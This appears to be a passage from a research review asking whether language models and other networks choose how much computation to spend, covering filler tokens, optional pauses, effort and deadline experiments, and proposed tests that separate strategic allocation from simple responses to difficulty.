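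Early models needed special training to benefit from filler tokens. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) inserted pause tokens at random points in pretraining text and excluded predictions from the loss when the target was a pause, so the model could learn to use pauses but not to produce them. The gains were consistent only when both pretraining and fine-tuning included pauses. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) taught small transformers to solve problems with dots in place of written reasoning. This worked only for problems whose parts can be solved in parallel, and only with training examples that broke the problems into such parts. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which had no such training, gained nothing from filler.

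### Filler in newer models

Many later models benefit from extra tokens without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems they had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, and repeating the problem five times helped just as much. The gain was the same when the prompt called the numbers distractors, so the model doesn't seem to need an instruction to use the extra tokens.

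Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of their results:

| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
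| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |

Filler tokens can help a model even when it cannot use them to work on the question. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B still benefited from filler tokens when the researchers stopped them from attending to anything before them, including the question. Filler also changes the positions of tokens and the pattern of attention, and either change could help a model slightly.

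In other cases the model clearly does work on the question in the filler tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question didn't help on their tasks, as expected, since a token can't attend to later ones. When the model had to add two facts, the logit lens showed the first fact in the early filler dots, the second in later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

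They also took pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts. They copied the attention keys and values stored at the filler positions in the first problem into the model's run on the second. The first problem's answer then rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The filler positions therefore carried information that the model used.

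In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decided how much filler to add and where. After seeing examples and an instruction not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. It gained about as much from 25 numbers it wrote itself as from filler supplied in the prompt, but it was copying a format rather than deciding which problems needed more filler. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to make Qwen3-235B better at using filler. The model came to strongly favour certain kinds, such as lists of fruits and colours, but filler gave it no lasting advantage.

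A model that automatically uses whatever filler it receives isn't choosing how much to think. Greenblatt describes the use of filler as very basic meta-cognition, which may be right in a loose sense.

### A predictor that can ask for time

To make that choice, a model needs a way to trigger more steps. One approach is to train it to do so when it is uncertain. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes training data with extra thinking steps wherever the model's probability for the correct next token falls below a threshold. The threshold doesn't account for whether the extra steps help, so this method directly teaches the model to detect difficulty.

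*Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lets the network learn where the extra steps help. The network still trains by predicting fixed text, but it can also output "don't know". In the sentence "Donald lost his mind", for example, the model can predict the word after "his" immediately or answer "don't know", which postpones the prediction to a pause token. It can do this up to three times before it must predict the word.

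Let dᵢ be the probability of "don't know" at step i, and tᵢ the probability of the correct token if the model answers at that step. The probability that it answers at step i is

sᵢ = d₁ × d₂ × … × dᵢ₋₁ × (1 − dᵢ)

where "don't know" is unavailable at the last step. The loss for the token is

ℓ = −log Σ sᵢ × γ^(i−1) × tᵢ

The discount γ sets the price of delay. If γ is 0.99, each postponement reduces the credit for a correct prediction by 1%.

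Suppose a model would give the correct word a probability of 40% immediately and 60% after one pause. Answering immediately gives a loss of 0.92, and waiting gives a loss of 0.52 after the discount, so training pushes the model to wait. If the pause would raise the probability only from 60% to 60.3%, the discount would lower that to 59.7%, so the model should answer immediately.

More generally, training raises dᵢ whenever

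expected discounted accuracy from waiting > γ^(i−1) × tᵢ

The left side covers all the remaining steps, so unlike the one-step rule, it can favour a pause that pays off only later.

A model that uses "don't know" well gets a lower loss on the same fixed text, so training can directly reward the visible choice of when to think. Ordinary prediction training can't do this, so Taylor's argument that good predictors must choose their thoughts had to rely on choices hidden inside the network.

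Unlike the value-of-computation formula, this incentive depends only on proportional improvements in the right word's probability, because the penalty for pausing is a percentage and the loss is a logarithm. A pause that raises the probability from 1% to 1.1% reduces the loss as much as one that raises it from 60% to 66%. The method therefore does little to discourage pauses on words the model will almost certainly get wrong, as long as pausing helps a little.

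### What the model gained and where it waited

Galashov and colleagues trained small Gemma models on web text with three pauses after every token. They compared their method with training that scores only the prediction at the last pause. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), so lower is better.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | Gemma 1 2B, fine-tuned | Gemma 1 2B, from scratch |
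|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 10.67 | 12.17 | 12.89 |
| Always answers after the third pause | 10.36 | 11.98 | 12.50 |
| Chooses when to answer | 10.13 | 11.66 | 12.05 |

The second and third rows use the same data and computation. About half of the total improvement came from the pauses, and the rest came from the new loss. A 4-billion-parameter model with one optional pause did as well as one with three compulsory pauses.

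The benefit of choosing when to answer varied between benchmarks. On school mathematics, compulsory pauses raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.2%, and choosing raised it only to 53.9%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compulsory pauses raised accuracy from 49.2% to 52.7%, and choosing raised it to 54.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, compulsory pauses left accuracy at 24.7%, and almost all of the gain, to 27.9%, came from choosing. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so even 27.9% is a weak result.

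Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from the loss blending predictions from several steps, rather than from good timing. A blend is often better than a single prediction, even with fixed weights. However, a variant that held the model close to a preset pattern of delays did worse, which suggests that the freedom to vary the timing helped.

The model rarely waited after fragments such as "didn" or words such as "according", where the next token is almost certain. It usually waited a long time after plural nouns such as "players" and "students", which many different words can follow. The delay after single letters and words such as "New" depended on the context.

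These patterns would also fit a model that waits whenever it is uncertain. A better test is whether it waits where waiting helps. The correlation between the probability of "don't know" and the improvement from one more step was 0.38 for the first step, 0.16 for the second and 0.27 for the third. So the model can predict the benefit of a pause, but only weakly. Uncertain predictions also have more room to improve, so a model that only detected difficulty might produce part of this correlation. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare tokens on which the model was equally uncertain.

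The main experiments set γ to 1, which put no penalty on delay, yet the model often answered before the last step. When the researchers set γ to 0.99, it answered considerably sooner and perplexity rose only slightly. But the correlations barely changed, at 0.38, 0.21 and 0.31, so the penalty shortened the delays without making the model much better at delaying when it helps. Like the networks with halting units, each model trained with a single penalty, so none had to adjust to a change in it.

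The model doesn't yet control how much computation runs, either. All three pauses follow every token, and the network processes them in parallel regardless of what it outputs. Its "don't know" output only determines which prediction counts. Galashov and colleagues describe a version that would insert pauses on request, but their experiments don't use it.

### Thinking about a word on request

Even with a fixed number of tokens and layers, a model could direct what its activations represent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested this in nine Claude models. Lindsey asked each model to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, he told the model not to think about the word.

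He measured the thought by comparing the activations h at each written token with a direction v for the word, taken from activations when the model was about to talk about it:

similarity = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Directions for other words provided a baseline.

Every model represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. The representation was weaker when the model was told not to, but in most models it was still above baseline. This difference typically appeared in the second half of the layers and was usually larger in the older, less capable models. In the Claude 3 models, the word was still present in the last layer, where it could affect what the model wrote, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded to baseline by that layer.

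When the prompt promised Opus 4.1 a reward if it thought about the word, the results were very similar to those from an instruction. The effect was much smaller or absent when the prompt offered the model a reward if the *user* thought about the word, so mentioning the word alongside a reward wasn't enough to produce it. But Lindsey didn't vary the size of the reward or add a drawback to thinking about the word, and the model may have treated the offer as an instruction.

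His simplest explanation is that the instruction could mark the coming sentence as relevant to the word, so that attention heads carry the word forward more strongly. This would not require the model to weigh benefits. Models may have learned to do this so that they could talk about a topic on request.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) reports a similar test on 25 open models. It combines six measures into a score from 0 (no control) to 1, and the models scored between 0.06 and 0.54. Most could strengthen a thought in steps when asked for intensity 1 to 4, and could place it near the beginning, middle or end of the sentence. None could confine it to a chosen layer. Newer models often scored lower than older ones, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored highest.

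The ability seems to come mostly from pretraining. In two Olmo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 by the end, and later training added only a few hundredths. Nothing in that training explicitly rewarded control over activations.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes Claude doing something closer to useful work than holding an unrelated word in mind. Researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. They used a method that identifies which words Claude's activations make it more likely to say later. It found "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, the correct steps in order. Claude can therefore start a short calculation on request while writing about something else. But the researchers specified the calculation, and the copied sentence didn't depend on the result.

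A model that allocated its computation strategically would start such a calculation without instruction when the result was likely to be needed, and would stop it when the main task needed the capacity. Kowalski and colleagues tested one side of this trade-off by having Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about an unrelated word. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 11% as the problems got harder, but at every level of difficulty it was about the same with or without the extra thought. The thought became somewhat weaker on the harder problems, possibly because the main task was taking priority, but possibly because the activations were more crowded.

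## How to tell strategic allocation from a response to difficulty

Harder problems usually repay more thinking, at least while the network can still solve them, so most of the behaviour described so far fits both explanations. To separate them, an experiment has to change the value of thinking while the difficulty stays the same, or the reverse. There are seven ways to do this:

| Test | What the experimenter changes | If the network only detects difficulty | If it allocates strategically |
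|---|---|---|---|
| Price | What each step of thinking costs | No change | Less thinking as the price rises |
| Stakes | What a right answer is worth | No change | More thinking as the reward rises |
| Usefulness | Whether further thinking helps, at equal difficulty | The same amount everywhere | More where it helps, little on hopeless problems |
| Substitution | Where the computation comes from | The behaviour stays while the input looks hard | The behaviour shrinks or disappears |
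| Intervention | The network's internal estimates of worth and of difficulty | Only the difficulty edit matters | The worth edit matters |
| Training history | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | It can develop anyway, from cues in the data | It doesn't develop |
| Transfer | Whether surface cues are reliable | The network follows the cues | It follows the benefit |

Test results can be harder to interpret than in these pure cases. A network with a good shortcut may pass a test within the range it trained on and fail outside it. A language model that does allocate computation strategically may also fail because it misreads a price or responds as if a promised reward might not exist.

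### Stating a price

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a question if it answers at once, and a 40%, 70%, 80% or 82% chance after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Experimenters can measure these chances by cutting the reasoning short at each length and making the model answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty for every thousand tokens is 0.05 points, the model should stop after 3,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.15 it should stop after 2,000, and with a penalty of 0.01 it should continue to 4,000. Experimenters can then state each penalty in the prompt, keep the question (and so its difficulty) the same, and see whether the stopping point changes as predicted.

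A stated budget is a much weaker test, because an instruction to use at most 2,000 tokens already sets the amount of computation and the model only has to obey. Even a penalty per token can act as a hint to be brief. One control is to multiply the reward and the penalty by the same number. The best amount of thinking is the same whether a right answer earns 10 points with a penalty of 0.5 per thousand tokens, or 1 point with a penalty of 0.05. A model that weighs the reward against the penalty should therefore write the same amount in both cases, while one that treats a larger penalty as a request for brevity would write less in the first.

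Some recent models have trained under conditions that could teach a real trade-off. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that sees a requested effort level b and loses reward for each reasoning token, with a price k(b) that falls exponentially as b rises. If p(ℓ) is the chance of solving a problem after ℓ tokens, the preferred length ℓ* is where one more token gains as much as it costs:

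p′(ℓ*) = k(b)

This is the value-of-computation rule, with a varying penalty for computation that the network has access to. Most of the stopping networks had neither a varying penalty nor access to the penalty's value. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a model called Inkling was also trained with an effort value and a penalty per token.

The formula's predictions could distinguish a model that weighs the gain from more tokens against a penalty per token from one that has merely learned a typical length for each effort level. If the gain from another token halves every thousand tokens, halving the penalty should add a thousand tokens. If the gain halves only every four thousand, the same change should add four thousand, and on a hopeless problem it should add nothing. A model that had only learned typical lengths wouldn't follow these differences. "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash"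 plots average length against effort on eight benchmarks, but averages can't show whether the extra tokens went to the right problems. The limited evidence from other models isn't encouraging. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* found that in the GPT-OSS models it examined, the effort setting hardly affected which problems got relatively more thinking.

Training can also make a model follow a number in its prompt without weighing any trade-off. *e1* (2025) describes a model that learned on mathematics questions to write more when the prompt gave a higher effort value, and then did the same in other subjects. Training worked similarly when the prompt expressed effort in "points". Developers may therefore have directly taught a model how to respond to a word like "points" or "cost", so experimenters need to know what the training prompts contained.

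Conversely, a network could in principle detect that more thinking isn't worth the penalty and still fail to stop. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) treats answering without thinking as a separate skill that a model doesn't gain just because its reasoning mode is switched off, and warns that hidden reasoning may continue behind a short visible answer. An experiment that penalizes thinking should therefore include a plain instruction to think less, to test whether the model can comply, and should count all the tokens, including hidden ones.

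### Deadlines and urgency

Under a deadline, extra tokens carry no penalty until time runs out, after which one more token forfeits the full value of the answer.

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5 whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample. The researchers presented the same 600 cases with several deadlines, each stated in the prompt. The tightest was 2.1 seconds, close to the median time the model took in thinking mode. With that deadline, 54.5% of the thinking-mode answers arrived within 2.1 seconds, compared with 51.8% with a 60-second deadline, so the tighter deadline barely sped up the model.

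A later comparison on 240 cases gave similar results. Stating the 2.1-second deadline instead of the 60-second one changed the value of the decisions that arrived in time by 0.012 for Haiku and 0.019 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1. Both confidence intervals include zero. Missing the short deadline lost a lot of value. In another 1,200 cases, answers produced with thinking that missed it would have gained an average of 0.251 over rejecting the sample had they arrived in time, while those that met it gained 0.051.

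This looks like a failure to adjust computation to the time cutoff, but the prompt made adjusting hard. It listed the cutoff among the task data and left out the default action that would follow a late answer. It is also unclear whether models can estimate how many tokens they produce per second. A fairer test would state the speed and the default action, and would check that the model can calculate how many tokens it can produce before the cutoff when asked.

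Plainer wording has more effect. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, gave six models 2,017 questions with and without an added sentence saying, for example, that the user was in a big hurry. The sentence reduced average response length by 10.6% on commonsense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on graduate-level science, and accuracy mostly held steady or rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models deliberately cut less where the task was harder. But the reasoning model QwQ-32B cut the most tokens on the hardest set, 515 compared with 98 on the commonsense questions. The added sentence also amounts to a request for a quick answer, so a model that simply obeyed it would write less too.

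The third experiment comes closer to penalizing each token. A model had to walk across an 8-by-8 grid to find a bomb before it exploded, and the model's reasoning used up the time, for example 5 seconds for every 500 tokens. QwQ and a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote less per move as time ran out. When the goal was a treasure and there was no clock, their reasoning stayed about the same length from move to move, so the shortening didn't come just from getting nearer to the goal. A Qwen model, whose reasoning was already short, hardly changed. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs cut its reasoning after the first move in every version, though more when there was a clock.

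Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain that result. But the model could also be responding to a falling clock as a familiar cue to hurry, and the published comparison doesn't vary how much clock time each token uses. If 500 tokens used 1 second in some games and 20 seconds in others, a model that took this difference into account would use more tokens in the first kind of game from the first move, when both clocks showed the same time.

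### Raising the stakes

In the simplest experiment on stakes, a model answers the same question many times, and only the points for a right answer change. The penalty per token must stay fixed and above zero, because without a penalty, even a seemingly negligible improvement justifies more thinking. Fan and colleagues' exams with random point values are the closest existing test of how stakes affect thinking length, and the points had little effect.

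Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models produce better work for outcomes they prefer. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking for each model that predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's entry won. Language models judged entries written for a high-ranked outcome against entries written for a low-ranked one. Entries for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

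When the outcome was fixed and the prompts instead differed in how strongly they stressed doing well, the more strongly worded one won 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore do better work when told it was important, and the judges could detect it, but they did not do so when the outcome was worth more to them. Attaching a harmful cause to the prize did lower the win rate, to 40.5% against a prompt with no cause, perhaps because training had made the models reluctant to help with such causes.

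The experiment didn't measure thinking, and the models had nothing to lose by trying hard. A model that always did its best would produce the same null result, although these models improved when urged to do well, which shows that they had room to improve. Models may also not believe that a sponsor exists.

People set a fairly low standard for strategic allocation. In an experiment reported in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), participants took roughly 13% longer when the prompt stressed a question's importance, and most of the increase came from commonsense questions.

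### Matching difficulty and varying usefulness

Two problems that are equally hard for a model now can benefit differently from more thinking. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 30% of the time after a thousand tokens, but by four thousand tokens its success rate rises to 80% on the first and stays at 30% on the second. A network that responds only to difficulty should think equally long about both, while a strategic one should think longer about the first.

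*To Think or Not to Think* (2026), which studies where longer reasoning helps, supplies part of the method. It estimates each question's difficulty from a model's average accuracy over repeated answers, sorts questions into easy, partly solvable and hard, and compares shorter and longer answers to the same question. It finds that the effect of length on accuracy depends on difficulty. For the matched pairs, experimenters would have to set the lengths themselves, because a model left to choose may write a long answer when its attempt is going badly.

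Unanswerable problems make the test sharper. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) removed information that a question needed and found that reasoning models then wrote two to four times as many tokens. The extra text didn't help them detect the missing information. They had often detected it early, but kept rereading the question and guessing at what the user meant. Models without reasoning training gave shorter answers and identified the problem quickly.

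Some work on an unanswerable question is reasonable, since finding out that it has no answer may take effort. The people in the importance experiment spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Writing several times as much after noticing the problem is different. We would expect that if unresolved doubt triggers more thinking whether or not thinking can resolve it.

Models do a bit better when they plan in advance. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) had 20 models divide a token budget among about 30 problems before attempting any. When the problems included unanswerable science questions, ten models left out an average of 26% of the unanswerable ones without extended reasoning and 47% with it. Recognising that a question is hopeless and stopping work on it may be fairly separate abilities.

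The models planned poorly on ordinary problems. Each model's budget was half of what it had needed for all the problems. A score of 0 meant the plan did no better than a random order, and 1 meant planning with perfect knowledge of how much computation each problem would take and what the result would be. The models averaged 0.10 when only the total budget was enforced, and −0.60 when the amount set aside for each problem was enforced too. Giving every selected problem an equal share would have closed 57% of the gap between these averages, so the models' own estimates were worse than an equal split.

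But TRIAGE scored each plan using a fixed earlier solution to each problem. If that solution took 3,000 tokens and the plan allowed 2,500, the model earned no points for the problem, even though it might have written a shorter solution under the limit. TRIAGE therefore mostly tests whether a model can predict how many tokens it usually uses. Every problem was worth one point, so TRIAGE doesn't test whether a model allocates more tokens to problems that are worth more.

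### Supplying the computation another way

If a network delays in order to compute, giving it time to compute before it has to act should make the delay unnecessary. The best example is the Sokoban agent, which moves in circles early in a level. When it was given six extra steps to think before moving, most of this circling disappeared, even though the board looked just as hard. This rules out a simple reaction to how the board looks. However, the agent could still be following a rule such as "wait while the plan is incomplete", without weighing the downside of waiting.

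In reasoning models, filler tokens can substitute for some of the written thinking, because they give the model room to compute without adding information about the question. A hint could also substitute for some of it, but a hint makes the question easier, so a difficulty detector would respond to it too. An experimenter could put 300 filler tokens after the question and then let the model reason in writing. If the model adjusts its written thinking to how much computation the question still needs, it should write less. The control is the same filler placed before the question, where the model can't use it.

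Problems with several independent parts would give the test its best chance, since filler only helps with work that can run in parallel.

### Editing worth and difficulty separately

Sheng and colleagues changed how long models thought by steering their activations along a direction from easy to hard questions. The experiment lacks a matching test that steers along a direction for how much a question is worth. Researchers could find this direction by giving a model identical questions with different point values and taking the difference between the average activations. They could then add that difference to the model's activations on new questions whose prompts mention no points. Applying the edit only before the thinking begins would keep it from directly disturbing the choice of each later word.

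If a model allocates its thinking strategically, raising its estimate of worth should make it think longer on problems where more thinking helps, but have little effect on hopeless ones. Raising its estimate of difficulty should make it think longer only to the extent that it expects more thinking to help. If the model merely detects difficulty, raising its estimate of worth would not change how long it thinks.

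*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) shows that something like the first edit is feasible. Adding a "high-stakes" direction to a trivial question, such as whether to walk or stretch, made a model's advice more cautious and hesitant, and subtracting it from serious questions made the advice more confident. But a cautious style alone can lengthen text, so an increase in tokens would be evidence of strategy only if the extra tokens went mainly to the problems where they were useful.

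### Changing the training and misleading the cues

If a network learns a behaviour because of a reward, the behaviour should not develop when the network is trained without that reward. Myopic training applies this test to pre-caching. For Sokoban, one could train an agent whose memory resets after every move, so that waiting can't improve its plan. If the agent still moved in circles, the circling would need another explanation.

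Experimenters could train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning while preventing it from using its reasoning trace when it answers. The reasoning could not then improve the answer, so any growth in the reasoning's length would have to come from the training method. Fatemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training a model on problems it never solved, and its answers still got longer.

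The test also has to account for the possibility that a model writes more on hard problems because it imitates the longer solutions that come with them. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) argues that this explanation only partly reflects how developers train reasoning models. The paper also uses content moderation dilemmas that vary in difficulty by design but are similar in length, so the length of the question isn't a cue. The dilemmas can't test whether thinking was worthwhile, because they have no correct answer and no answer counts as better than another.

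Transfer tests go further by using problems whose surface cues are misleading. Multiplying a list of 40 numbers looks laborious, but if one of them is zero, the answer is immediate. Factoring a six-digit number is a short request that takes far more work. A model that judges difficulty by the length of the problem will use too much computation on the first and too little on the second. The model should see enough examples to learn both tasks, but not enough to learn a set amount of computation for each.

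Most existing results are evidence against strategic allocation. Moosa and colleagues' stopping networks kept adding steps on unfamiliar sizes where accuracy had collapsed. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason more briefly about the same problem, and check their work less, when extra context surrounds it. When the researchers added an instruction to check everything again to shortened attempts at olympiad problems, both models they tested became more accurate, so the context had suppressed reasoning that would have helped.

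### Why a probe is weak evidence

Training a probe to read the value of thinking from a network's activations does not replace the steps above, because the probe can succeed for the wrong reason. On a counting task, for example, it can predict the length of thinking from the length of the input. It can also use the topic if a model writes more about mathematics than about history.

Correcting for the length of a model's reasoning can reverse a result. Gjølbye and colleagues correlated the difficulty of programming problems with how directly a model's activations travelled during its reasoning. The median correlation across six reasoning models was −0.73 before they corrected for length and +0.41 after.

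The network may also not use the information that a probe detects. In the Sokoban agent, a probe predicted which box the agent would move next with an F1 score of 74.2%, but when Taufeeque and colleagues used the probe to edit the agent's activations, its behaviour changed as intended in only 5.5% of cases.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on the probe itself in 2019, which they called a control task. In their version, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. The comparison is

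selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its accuracy may come from memorising. To apply this control to thinking length, researchers could assign each question template a random length and train the same kind of probe to predict that length for new questions from the template.

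A control task won't catch the problem with input length, because input length is real information that a simple probe can read with high selectivity. That needs a baseline that predicts thinking length from input length and topic alone, so that researchers can report what the activations add:

gain = R²(input length, topic and activations) − R²(input length and topic)

R² is the share of variation that a prediction explains, measured here on new questions. If the baseline explains 60% and adding the activations raises that to 63%, reporting only the 63% would be misleading, because the activations added just 3 percentage points.

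A stronger test uses questions that match in length, topic and current success rate but differ in how much another thousand tokens would help. If a probe can distinguish the questions that would benefit more from those that would benefit less, it is detecting something close to the value of further thinking. Researchers could then edit the model's activations along the probe's direction to test whether the model uses that information.

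### The cases compared

The table below shows how the main cases did on the seven tests. "Partly" means that the results were in the right direction but weak, or that they appeared only when researchers trained a separate network for each penalty on computation. "Untried" means that no experiment described here ran the test. An intervention counts only if it edited an estimate of how much computation was worth. The usefulness result for planned words comes from the experiment on "a" and "an", where models activated the coming noun about as strongly when it made no difference to the article as when it did.

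| Case | Who sets the budget | Training | Price | Stakes | Usefulness | Substitution | Intervention | Training history | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with a learned stopping rule | Network, up to the designer's maximum | Prediction, usually with a penalty on steps | Partly | Untried | Untried | Untried | Untried | Failed on one task: depth followed the work without a penalty | Failed |
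| Language models that pre-cache | Designer | Prediction | Untried | Untried | Untried | Untried | Untried | Passed on artificial tasks, small effect on ordinary text | Untried |
| Language models that plan words | Designer | Prediction, then reward in some models | Untried | Untried | Failed | Untried | Untried | Untried | Untried |
| Predictor with optional pauses | Designer sets the pauses, model picks when to answer | Prediction | Partly | Untried | Partly | Untried | Untried | Untried | Untried |
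| Sokoban agent | Agent, up to a time limit | Reward | Partly | Untried | Untried | Passed | Untried | Untried | Failed |
| Maze network with rollouts | Network, up to a time limit | Mainly reward | Untried | Untried | Partly | Untried | Untried | Untried | Untried |
| Network that chooses what to consider | Network | Reward | Partly | Untried | Passed | Untried | Untried | Untried | Untried |
| Reasoning models | Model, within the user's settings | Prediction, then usually reward | Mixed | Failed | Failed | Untried | Untried | Mixed | Failed |
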